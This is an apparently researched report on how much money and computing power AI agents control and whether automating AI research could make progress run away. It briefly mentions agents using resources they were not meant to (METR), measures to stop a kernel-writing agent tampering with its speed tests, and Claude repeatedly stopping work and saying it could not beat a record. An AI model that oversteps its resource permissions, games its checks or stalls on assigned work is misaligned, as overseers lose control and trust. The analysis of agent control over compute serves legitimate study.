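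Professional managers mostly keep agents at the lowest level. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* cites a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 55% of asset managers worldwide said AI was part of the investment process for at least one of their strategies. In response to another question, 91% said they planned to use more AI over the following year. Neither figure shows how much money AI decides about, since a firm that uses a chatbot to summarise reports for one fund could count towards the 55%. The case for agents in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) is also that they can help human managers by analysing investments and risks at scale.

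The High Conviction US Equity AI-Managed ETF (HIAI) goes further. Anyone can buy shares in this fund on a stock exchange, and an agent called BAILA chooses its investments. Tal Schwartz, chief executive of the company behind the fund, says that the AI "isn't helping a portfolio manager make decisions. It makes them." BAILA is at the middle level because investors decide how much money goes into the fund and people decided that it would hold US shares. BAILA stands for Bayesian AI Learning Algorithm, which suggests a statistical system that updates its estimates as new data arrive. Such a system need not contain a language model, so we may learn little from the fund about what agents like Claude could do with money.

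The fund only launched in the summer, and a few months of returns are too little evidence to tell skill from luck. Suppose a manager really beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the result in any one year is typically about 6 points above or below that average. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the average is 6/√*n* points. A common minimum standard is that the advantage be twice as large as the uncertainty, which requires √*n* to be 6, or 36 years of returns. A fund that holds only a few stocks would vary more from year to year and need even longer.

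Choosing the best of many funds makes the problem worse. If 100 agents trade at random and each has an even chance of beating the market in a given year, about three of them will beat it five years running. An advertisement showing only those three would look impressive. Don Cody, who runs a small asset management firm, told The Daily Upside that AI can create a hundred strategies in a day but can't tell which will survive a kind of market nobody has seen before. Better evidence would require choosing all the agents in advance, running them all with real money and reporting every result, including trading costs.

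### Payments of a few cents

Agents also buy things for their own work. A developer puts money in a digital wallet, and the agent uses it to buy live web data, computing power, software tools or answers from a more capable AI model without asking a person each time. Most of the public data on these payments covers x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests a service, receives a price and pays in cryptocurrency to get the service. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar.

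Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Coinbase's Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that more than 87% were for less than ten cents. Those small payments totalled less than about $14 million.

Chainalysis also found that the median time between the first deposit into an agent's wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. These wallets fit the middle level of control, because the agent can't spend more than the developer deposits. This limit matters less if the developer has set the wallet to refill automatically and rarely looks at the balance.

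Whether AI agents make these payments is disputed. TRM Labs, another company that tracks cryptocurrency, finds that most x402 traffic does not come from AI agents. It counted $52.7 million over 198.9 million settlements, an average of about 26 cents. Chainalysis counted payments on one blockchain, so the two totals may not cover the same activity, but both are made up of very small purchases. TRM's average is consistent with most payments being under ten cents if the rest are much larger. If 87% of its payments were under ten cents, as in Chainalysis's data, the other 13% would average at least $1.37.

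Payment records can't resolve this disagreement, because they show that a program paid but not what kind of program it was. A simple script that buys a weather report every minute produces the same record as an agent that decided it needed one. If agents account for less than half of the money as well as less than half of the traffic, they have spent under about $26 million through x402.

Agents may influence more money by giving advice than by making payments themselves. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok and a large shopping platform, chatbot links led to about 5% of purchases in October 2026 and more than 20% of purchases of products such as supplements, according to marketing-firm data reported in The Straits Times' *China's Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*. Given Douyin's size, those purchases are probably worth far more than all x402 payments so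 far. But the shopper still decides, and might have bought the same product without the link.

### How small the sums are

The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, most of them for AI. Even $100 billion a year, well below the real total, is about $11 million an hour. At that rate, TRM's $52.7 million, which includes payments that didn't come from agents, would cover less than five hours of this spending, and Luna's $100,000 would cover about half a minute.

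The amount that agents manage in investment accounts could be much larger, but trading volumes and surveys of asset managers don't measure it. An agent that trades a client's shares also can't spend the proceeds on chips unless the client lets it. Agents could pay for AI growth only if they made profits and were free to reinvest them, and so far they have lost money in the real businesses with published accounts.

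## How much computing power do AI agents control?

Agents inside an AI company can use a lot of computing power without spending any money, because they run on chips the company already has. Managing computing power can mean writing code that gets more work out of each chip, starting and stopping jobs within a quota that a person set, dividing a quota among competing projects, or renting or buying more chips. There is good public evidence that agents write efficient code, and some that they run their own jobs. Outside small experiments, there is almost no public evidence that they divide chips among projects or obtain more chips.

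### Code that gets more out of each chip

Most of the computation in training a model happens in kernels, small programs that run on the chip and do operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Doubling a kernel's speed frees half the chip time it used. Few engineers can write very fast kernels for Nvidia's chips, so developers often rely on a compiler, a program that optimises code automatically.

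In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. They started with ByteDance's Seed1.6 model and gave it 6,000 practice problems, each a piece of working code to speed up. The agent measured the original code, then wrote, ran and revised a kernel, taking up to 200 turns.

A kernel scored −1 if it gave wrong answers and 1 if it was correct. The score rose to 2 if the kernel was also more than 5% faster than the standard version, and to 3 if it beat the compiler's version by the same margin. Dai and colleagues used these fixed scores instead of raw speed because some kernels are easy to speed up enormously and would have dominated the training. They also locked the scripts that measured speed so that the agent could not tamper with them.

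They then tested the agent on KernelBench, a public set of 250 problems.

| Model | Kernels faster than the compiler's | Average speed (compiler = 1) | Average speed on the 50 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | 96.8% | 2.11 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.6% | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.4% | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Seed1.6 before this training | 27.2% | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The specialised training tripled Seed1.6's average speed. Clark points out in his newsletter, *Import AI 448*, that without such training Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct kernels more than 90% of the time, compared with 74% for Seed1.6. The same training would probably improve those models too.

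As with faster coding, a faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. If a kernel takes up a share s of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the total time falls by

s × (1 − 1/k)

Google's agent AlphaEvolve made one routine in the training of the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine had therefore taken up about 5% of the time. Even making it 2.11 times as fast would have saved only about 3%. Companies also tune their most important kernels by hand, which leaves an agent less room to improve them than to improve code generated by a compiler.

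### A scheduler that an agent wrote

Data centres also waste computing power when jobs fit together badly. A machine with no free memory can't take another job, even if its processors are half idle. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, tries to prevent this.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Google had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across its data centres, hardware and software. According to Google Cloud, one of these, a new scheduling method, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's global computing resources. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI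 chip, at the end of 2025. Saving 0.7% of that would free the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s.

AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that saved chips, but it does not control those chips. Google's staff put the rule into service, and ordinary software now applies it. AlphaEvolve did not write the rule by judging whether one team's project matters more than another's.

Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its next AI chips, which will include a circuit that the agent proposed, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the agent also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of data that a chip can reach quickly. Similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google reported these results about a product it sells, and it did not say how much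 the new circuit improves the chip.

### Starting and stopping jobs

The best public evidence on agents running their own jobs comes from *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) by Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training services. Two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, competed for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT contest. In this version, contestants mainly change the optimiser, the method that adjusts a model after each training step, and the winner is whoever reaches a target quality in the fewest steps.

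The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to about 42 chips running day and night for two weeks. Claude lowered the record to 2,930 steps, from the human record of 2,990.

The agents chose what to run and when, but they had the lowest priority on the machines. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that they could submit jobs only to idle chips, and that the system cancelled a job as soon as a person needed the chip. Claude also left its share of the chips unused for about a third of the time. Every nine or ten hours it stopped, said it couldn't beat the record, and waited for Bakouch to tell it to continue. Codex almost never stopped.

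Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was then 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. It saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the rest of the run, so the first 190 or so GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) saved about as many steps as the next 1,500.

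None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The experiments were also tiny compared with research at a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Companies have disclosed much less about their own agents. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up a system. The list of permissions that Chan and colleagues proposed would show whether agents at other companies can start training runs. There is no public evidence that an agent has started the main training run of a leading model on its own authority.

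### How companies divide their chips

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the most recent figures. The table shows how the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, as calculated by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
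| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and gave research a larger share in 2024.

Only a small part of the research share goes to training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably somewhat lower than their share of the money.

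If Anthropic's final runs also took between 10% and 23% of its research spending, it had roughly $5 billion left for the rest of its research in those six months. Someone has to divide that money among thousands of possible experiments.

Some computing power also goes to running the agents themselves, and no company has published how much. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will use 5–10% of its computing power to run its research AIs, and much more on their experiments. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, each using the $7,000 a day that OpenAI says its 90th-percentile researcher used in August, 250 working days would cost $1.75 billion at customer prices. That would be 3.5% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. This is only a rough check, because the number of researchers is a guess, the heaviest users cost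 more than $7,000 a day, and use is growing fast.

An agent can direct far more computing power than it runs on. It might spend a few cents writing an instruction that starts a million-dollar training run.

The available evidence suggests that people decide how to divide computing power between whole projects. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool for all its work but does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI described one reallocation in detail. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of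 the chips counted.

No company has disclosed that it lets an agent divide chips among projects. But an agent could have a large influence on such decisions even if a person signed off on each one, because people might adopt its recommendations without much change. Chan and colleagues proposed a measure of AI's part in high-stakes decisions that would include such recommendations.

### Sixteen ideas and 960 hours

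How a team divides its chips can matter as much as how many it has. Suppose a team has 960 GPU-hours and 16 ideas to test. If it splits the hours equally, each idea gets 60, and the team learns a little about all of them.

The team could instead split the hours into four rounds of 240 and drop the weaker half of the ideas after each round, a method called successive halving.

| Round | Ideas left | Hours for each | Total so far for each survivor |
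|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 4 | 60 | 105 |
| 4 | 2 | 120 | 225 |

Successive halving gives the two finalists 225 GPU-hours each, nearly four times what each idea gets under an equal split of the same total. If an idea needs 200 GPU-hours before the team can tell whether it works, successive halving could give it enough, but the equal split would not. Giving every idea 225 GPU-hours would take 3,600 in total.

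People at Prime Intellect used a similar method on the agents themselves. They started at least three runs for most models, picked the best after 24 hours and gave it more time if it looked promising. The agents divided their hours among ideas, but people decided which agents got more.

### When early results mislead

Successive halving works only if an idea's early results are a good guide to its later ones. Suppose the best of the 16 ideas has a 90% chance of surviving each cut. Its chance of surviving the three cuts before the final round is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%, so the team would unknowingly drop its best idea more than a quarter of the time.

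Random variation is one reason a worse idea can beat a better one in an experiment. Training starts from random numbers, so the same method gives slightly different results each time. Suppose one idea is better than another by one standard deviation of the variation between runs. If the team runs each idea once, the worse idea scores higher about 24% of the time. With three runs each, that falls to about 11%, and with eight, to about 2%. But eight runs take eight times as much computing power as one, so the team can test fewer ideas.

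In Prime Intellect's larger experiment, nearly all the models found similar ideas, so much of the difference between strong and weak models came from how well they handled this trade-off. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one seed. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when they expected the result to justify the extra computing power. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent also discovered that it could compare two methods on the same seed. Most of the random variation then cancels out, so the agent can detect smaller differences with the same computing power.

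More runs don't help when the test itself is faulty. Grok 4.5 rejected a useful technique twice because of bugs in its own code.

Some good ideas also look bad at first. A method that makes large adjustments to the model for longer can be behind halfway through training and ahead at the end, so a 15-hour test might reject it. Other ideas work only in combination. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made the results worse separately but better together, and Claude Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned under an older method. Successive halving would have permanently discarded these ideas.

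The team could hold back a tenth of its budget, or 96 hours, to retest rejected ideas. Each finalist would then get about 202 hours instead of 225, and the team could retest seven of the rejected ideas, each for as long as it ran in the first round.

An AI company's most expensive mistake may be trusting tests on small models. Bakouch notes that people often say many methods from the speedrun contest don't work at a larger scale. A company that picks the wrong method from these tests finds out only after a large training run.

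### Obtaining new capacity

The closest public example of an agent obtaining chips comes from SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for running jobs on many cloud services. In its experiment, Claude Code read the tool's instructions, then launched and managed groups of GPUs by itself. A short file for each experiment specified the type of chip. People had given the agent access to the cloud services, so they still controlled its limits, but it did not need them to set up each machine. SkyPilot was also promoting its own product.

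Agents can buy small amounts of computing power with the same payments of a few cents that they already make for other services. They have sometimes used resources they weren't meant to, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In March 2026, Clark thought agents might be procuring their own computing power "in a couple of years".

Buying computing power for a leading AI company is a very different job. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's contracts for new capacity at about $800 billion over about ten years. They include about $161 billion in five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, which Anthropic can cancel only if Broadcom defaults. Anthropic can leave a deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice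 once the initial periods end in early 2027.

There is no public evidence that an agent chose, negotiated or approved any of these contracts. Even an agent with permission to buy chips would not get large numbers of them quickly. Anthropic says that it bought much of its current capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that the short-term capacity it buys when demand exceeds supply usually costs more.

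## When does handing research to agents make progress run away?

Agents now do much of the work of carrying out research at the leading AI companies, but people still buy the chips and decide who gets them. If progress ran away soon, it would have to come mostly from better software running on chips that people had already bought. Whether that could happen depends on how much faster research goes when agents do part of it, and on whether each software improvement makes the next one come sooner.

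### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − f) days, and AI needs 100 × f/k days for its part. The project therefore goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

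Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. If Claude did that work instantly and sped up nothing else, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude took a tenth of the usual time, research would go 1.31 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the same calculation, AI would have to do 41% of the work (1 − 1/1.7) instantly, or a larger share if the work took any time.

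| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 41% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The 26% of the work that Claude led and the overall speedup of 1.7 times can both be right, because Claude also collaborated on roughly another 64%. If Claude made the tasks it led ten times as fast and left a tenth of the work untouched, the tasks it collaborated on would only have to go about 1.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall. This is only a rough check, because the index measures how much Claude did, not how much time it saved.

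Amdahl's law is pessimistic in assuming that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, when in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. The Cobb-Douglas formula that METR used for researcher uplift accounts for this. With it, a tenfold speed-up on 26% of the work gives an overall speed-up of 10<sup>0.26</sup>, or about 1.8, instead of the 1.31 from Amdahl's law. But the formula sets no upper limit on the overall speed-up, so it probably overestimates it once AI is very fast.

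Under either formula, the speed-up stays constant if AI does a fixed share of the work at a fixed speed. A company that does research 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI this year will have the same speed-up next year, unless AI gets faster or takes over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises k. More capable software takes over tasks that only people could do, which raises f.

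Under Amdahl's law, the gains from efficiency alone soon level off. If people still do 10% of the work, adding AI researchers can make the project at most ten times as fast. Halving the human share to 5% would double that limit. The poor results on research taste therefore matter a lot for forecasts, because if judgement is the last thing that people do better, it sets the limit however fast agents write code.

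### From a speed-up to a feedback loop

To find out whether gains feed on themselves, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computation it needs to reach a given ability, and let R be the total research input. In Jones's model,

improvement in A per year = A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

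The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. When β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage gains shrink as the software gets better. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the research effort only doubles the amount of work that gets done.

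Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

More research raises software's growth rate, but that rate falls as software improves because the easy ideas have already been found. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Each time the research input doubles, software can double r times before its growth falls back to the old rate.

Research input combines labour L with computing power for experiments K:

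R = L<sup>1−a</sup> × K<sup>a</sup>

Here a is computing power's share of the input. When a is 0, experiments need no chips. When it is 2/3, a 1% increase in chips helps twice as much as a 1% increase in labour.

For a software-only intelligence explosion, K stays fixed. Suppose AI also does all the research labour. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in step with A and R grows as A<sup>1−a</sup>. Putting this into the growth rate gives

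growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ(1−a) − β</sup>

Growth speeds up as A rises only if the exponent is positive, which means λ(1 − a) > β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

r(1 − a) > 1

r has to exceed 1 if a is 0, and 3 if a is 2/3. The threshold works like criticality in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away below that point and grows above it.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so r = 1.25, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months.

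| | a = 0 | a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| r(1 − a) | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| Tenth doubling | 26 days | 4.6 years |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 17 months | 16 years |

Progress can still speed up dramatically if the threshold is missed. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose research labour jumped a thousandfold overnight, with a = 2/3 and the same λ and β. Research input would rise tenfold, since 1,000<sup>1/3</sup> is 10, and so would the growth rate. Growth would then slow as ideas became harder to find. If software had been getting three times as efficient each year, growth would take about 21 months to drop back to that rate. By then software would be about 140 times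 as efficient, compared with about seven times at the old pace. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also count this kind of one-off jump as an intelligence explosion, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

The model counts extra copies of an AI but not extra intelligence, even though a million copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would make little progress on AI research. It also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a big enough increase in researchers produces almost instant progress. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, economists have mostly checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates forecasters now put into them.

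### Why the same data can put r above or below 1

Cunningham and colleagues show that when software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are hard to measure, and the resulting value of r depends heavily on how one treats computing power.

According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year between 2022 and 2025 and its staff by about 2.3, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. The growth rates are the logarithms of these factors, which are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If researchers are the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If computing power counts for two thirds of the input, research input grew at 1.15 and r is about 0.96. On a fixed stock of chips, only the researchers' third of the input can grow, so the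 number to compare with 1 is 0.96 × 1/3, or 0.32.

The two-thirds figure comes from company spending. A company that divides its research budget sensibly spends on each input in proportion to how much a small percentage increase in that input would help, so the share spent on chips is an estimate of a. Epoch AI guessed that this share is between 59% and 75%. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, has a = 0.45, so r would have to exceed 1.8.

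Eth and Davidson measured research input by the number of human researchers in each field and compared its growth with software gains in several areas. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computation needed for a given result fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, a doubling of efficiency about every 15 months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so r was above 1. But if the growth in chips over the same years caused some of the software gains, counting only people attributes too much of those gains to researchers, and the estimate of r is too high.

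Epoch AI also tried counting published papers in three fields, and got central estimates above 1 with ranges that included values below 1. Papers are a poor measure too, because a count of one field's papers can miss useful research from another. For example, language models rely heavily on "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision. Such omissions make measured research input grow too slowly or too quickly, depending on what is missing.

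Epoch AI concluded that these methods can reveal little more and that researchers should run experiments. It suggested giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how many improvements they find, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Such experiments are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose replacing some of the people with AI agents, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

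### How fast do algorithms improve?

One of the two inputs to the estimate of r is the rate at which software improves, and published rates differ enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle. Most are for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For the whole training process, including later stages, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, and Ho estimated 10 in February 2026.

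The table shows what each rate would mean if research input tripled every year, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assume. The values in the last two columns have to exceed 1 for software progress to keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | r(1 − a) with a = 0.45 | r(1 − a) with a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
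| 3× | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.15 | 0.70 |

Only the tenfold rate reaches the threshold, and only if computing power's share is the smaller of the two. The table may understate r for the lower rates, though, because it counts all the research input but only the output from pretraining, which is just part of what researchers work on.

Whether progress runs away also depends on where the gains come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times as efficient each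 year.

This counts somewhat against an explosion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, filtering pretraining text looks like a gain that companies can make only once. Data for later training may be easier to keep improving, especially if AI learns to write it. The experiment was also tiny. Its largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about ten million times fewer than a training run of 10<sup>26</sup>, and it could only test recipes and data that companies had made public.

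These rates all concern the computation needed to train a model. But the derivation's assumption that AI labour grows in step with A depends on the computation needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for training and running, and that a proper estimate would use both.

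### Does a shortage of chips stop the loop?

The result is sensitive to a, and so to how well labour can substitute for chips. The formula above treats a as constant, but if labour is a poor substitute, a rises as AI makes labour plentiful. In that case, the formula makes runaway progress look more likely than it is.

Suppose a third of an experiment's time is labour and two thirds is waiting for chips. Under Amdahl's law, ten times as much labour gives a speed-up of 1.43, and unlimited labour gives 1.5. The formula that holds a at 2/3 gives 2.15 for ten times as much labour and has no ceiling. After the tenfold increase, waiting for chips takes up about 95% of the time, so a is about 0.95 and r would have to exceed 21 for progress to run away.

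Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative price of chips and researchers to try to measure how easily AI companies replace one with the other, known as the elasticity of substitution. When it is near 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra chips is useless. When it is well above 1, labour can largely replace chips. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When they accounted for the growing number of chips needed for experiments on the scale of leading models, the estimate fell to about 0, which would rule out an explosion whatever the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited.

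Their pessimistic version may not apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. Its largest training runs could not keep growing, so experiments at that scale would stop needing more computing power. They would need less only if better software made them more efficient.

Eth and Davidson rely on exactly that. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes each experiment s% cheaper. Then the same chips run more experiments as A rises, and the condition becomes

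r(1 − a(1 − s)) > 1

With a = 2/3, r must exceed 3 if experiments keep needing the same amount of compute (s = 0), 1.5 if s = 0.5, and 1 if the compute they need falls as fast as the software improves (s = 1). Much of the disagreement about the compute bottleneck is about the value of s, and nobody has published a measurement of it. It could be low if researchers have to test ideas near the full size of the models they sell, because they would use every gain in efficiency to run a better test instead of reducing the compute it needs.

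Choosing experiments better would have the same effect as making them cheaper. Successive halving is one way, but a team can make that gain only once. Judgement would have to improve with every round of better software to keep the loop going, and newer models showed no improvement in the TASTE rerun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests further ways round the bottleneck, including better predictions from small experiments, a shift to methods that need fewer chips, and progress that needs no experiments, such as a more efficient way to do the same mathematics.

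OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. In the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects that AI could produce a rapid series of basic improvements in pretraining "as soon as 2027", much as OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another once they were good enough. If a lack of insight has been holding back progress, chips are less of a limit. But unlike a mathematical proof, a new training method has to be checked with a training run, which takes computing power.

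### When a method only works at scale

Predictions from small experiments are risky because some methods barely help small models but greatly help large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves on older designs by a lot in large training runs but by relatively little in small ones.

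This affects the estimates of r as well as the experiments. Software efficiency and computing power grew together, so part of what looks like better software may be a gain that only the extra chips made possible. If computing power stopped growing, that part would stop too. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. Past that limit, even if many AI researchers kept finding better methods, the company couldn't benefit from them until it had more chips.

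Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that algorithms that help more at larger scale make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who compares old and new software at today's scale credits the method with the full factor of four, although much of that gain came from scaling up. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare each new method with the previous one every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so growth in scale can explain little of the measured gain. His argument depends mostly on this guess, and he calls on companies to publish the data that would test it.

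### Anthropic's training runs were smaller than people thought

In December 2026, Anthropic released some of the best evidence so far on whether progress needs ever larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki had published the same measure for OpenAI's models and proposed that companies use it to set common limits on progress.

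Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports, from a clarification on Twitter, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks the Mythos and Fable models were probably exceptions that used more.

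For a leading company, 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not much. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training achieved a third of that, the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would need about three days. Anthropic's scores were rising faster than ever, so the size of the final training run can't have been holding progress back.

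Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index also supports this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, and scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences are larger among OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
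| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mostly reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before the speed-up, and at that rate 22 points is about a year and a half of progress.

Kaplan concludes that algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. This weakens the argument that better algorithms only help in larger runs. It weakens the argument about experiments much less, because final training runs use a small part of companies' research chips, and Anthropic had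 far more chips in 2026 than the year before. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

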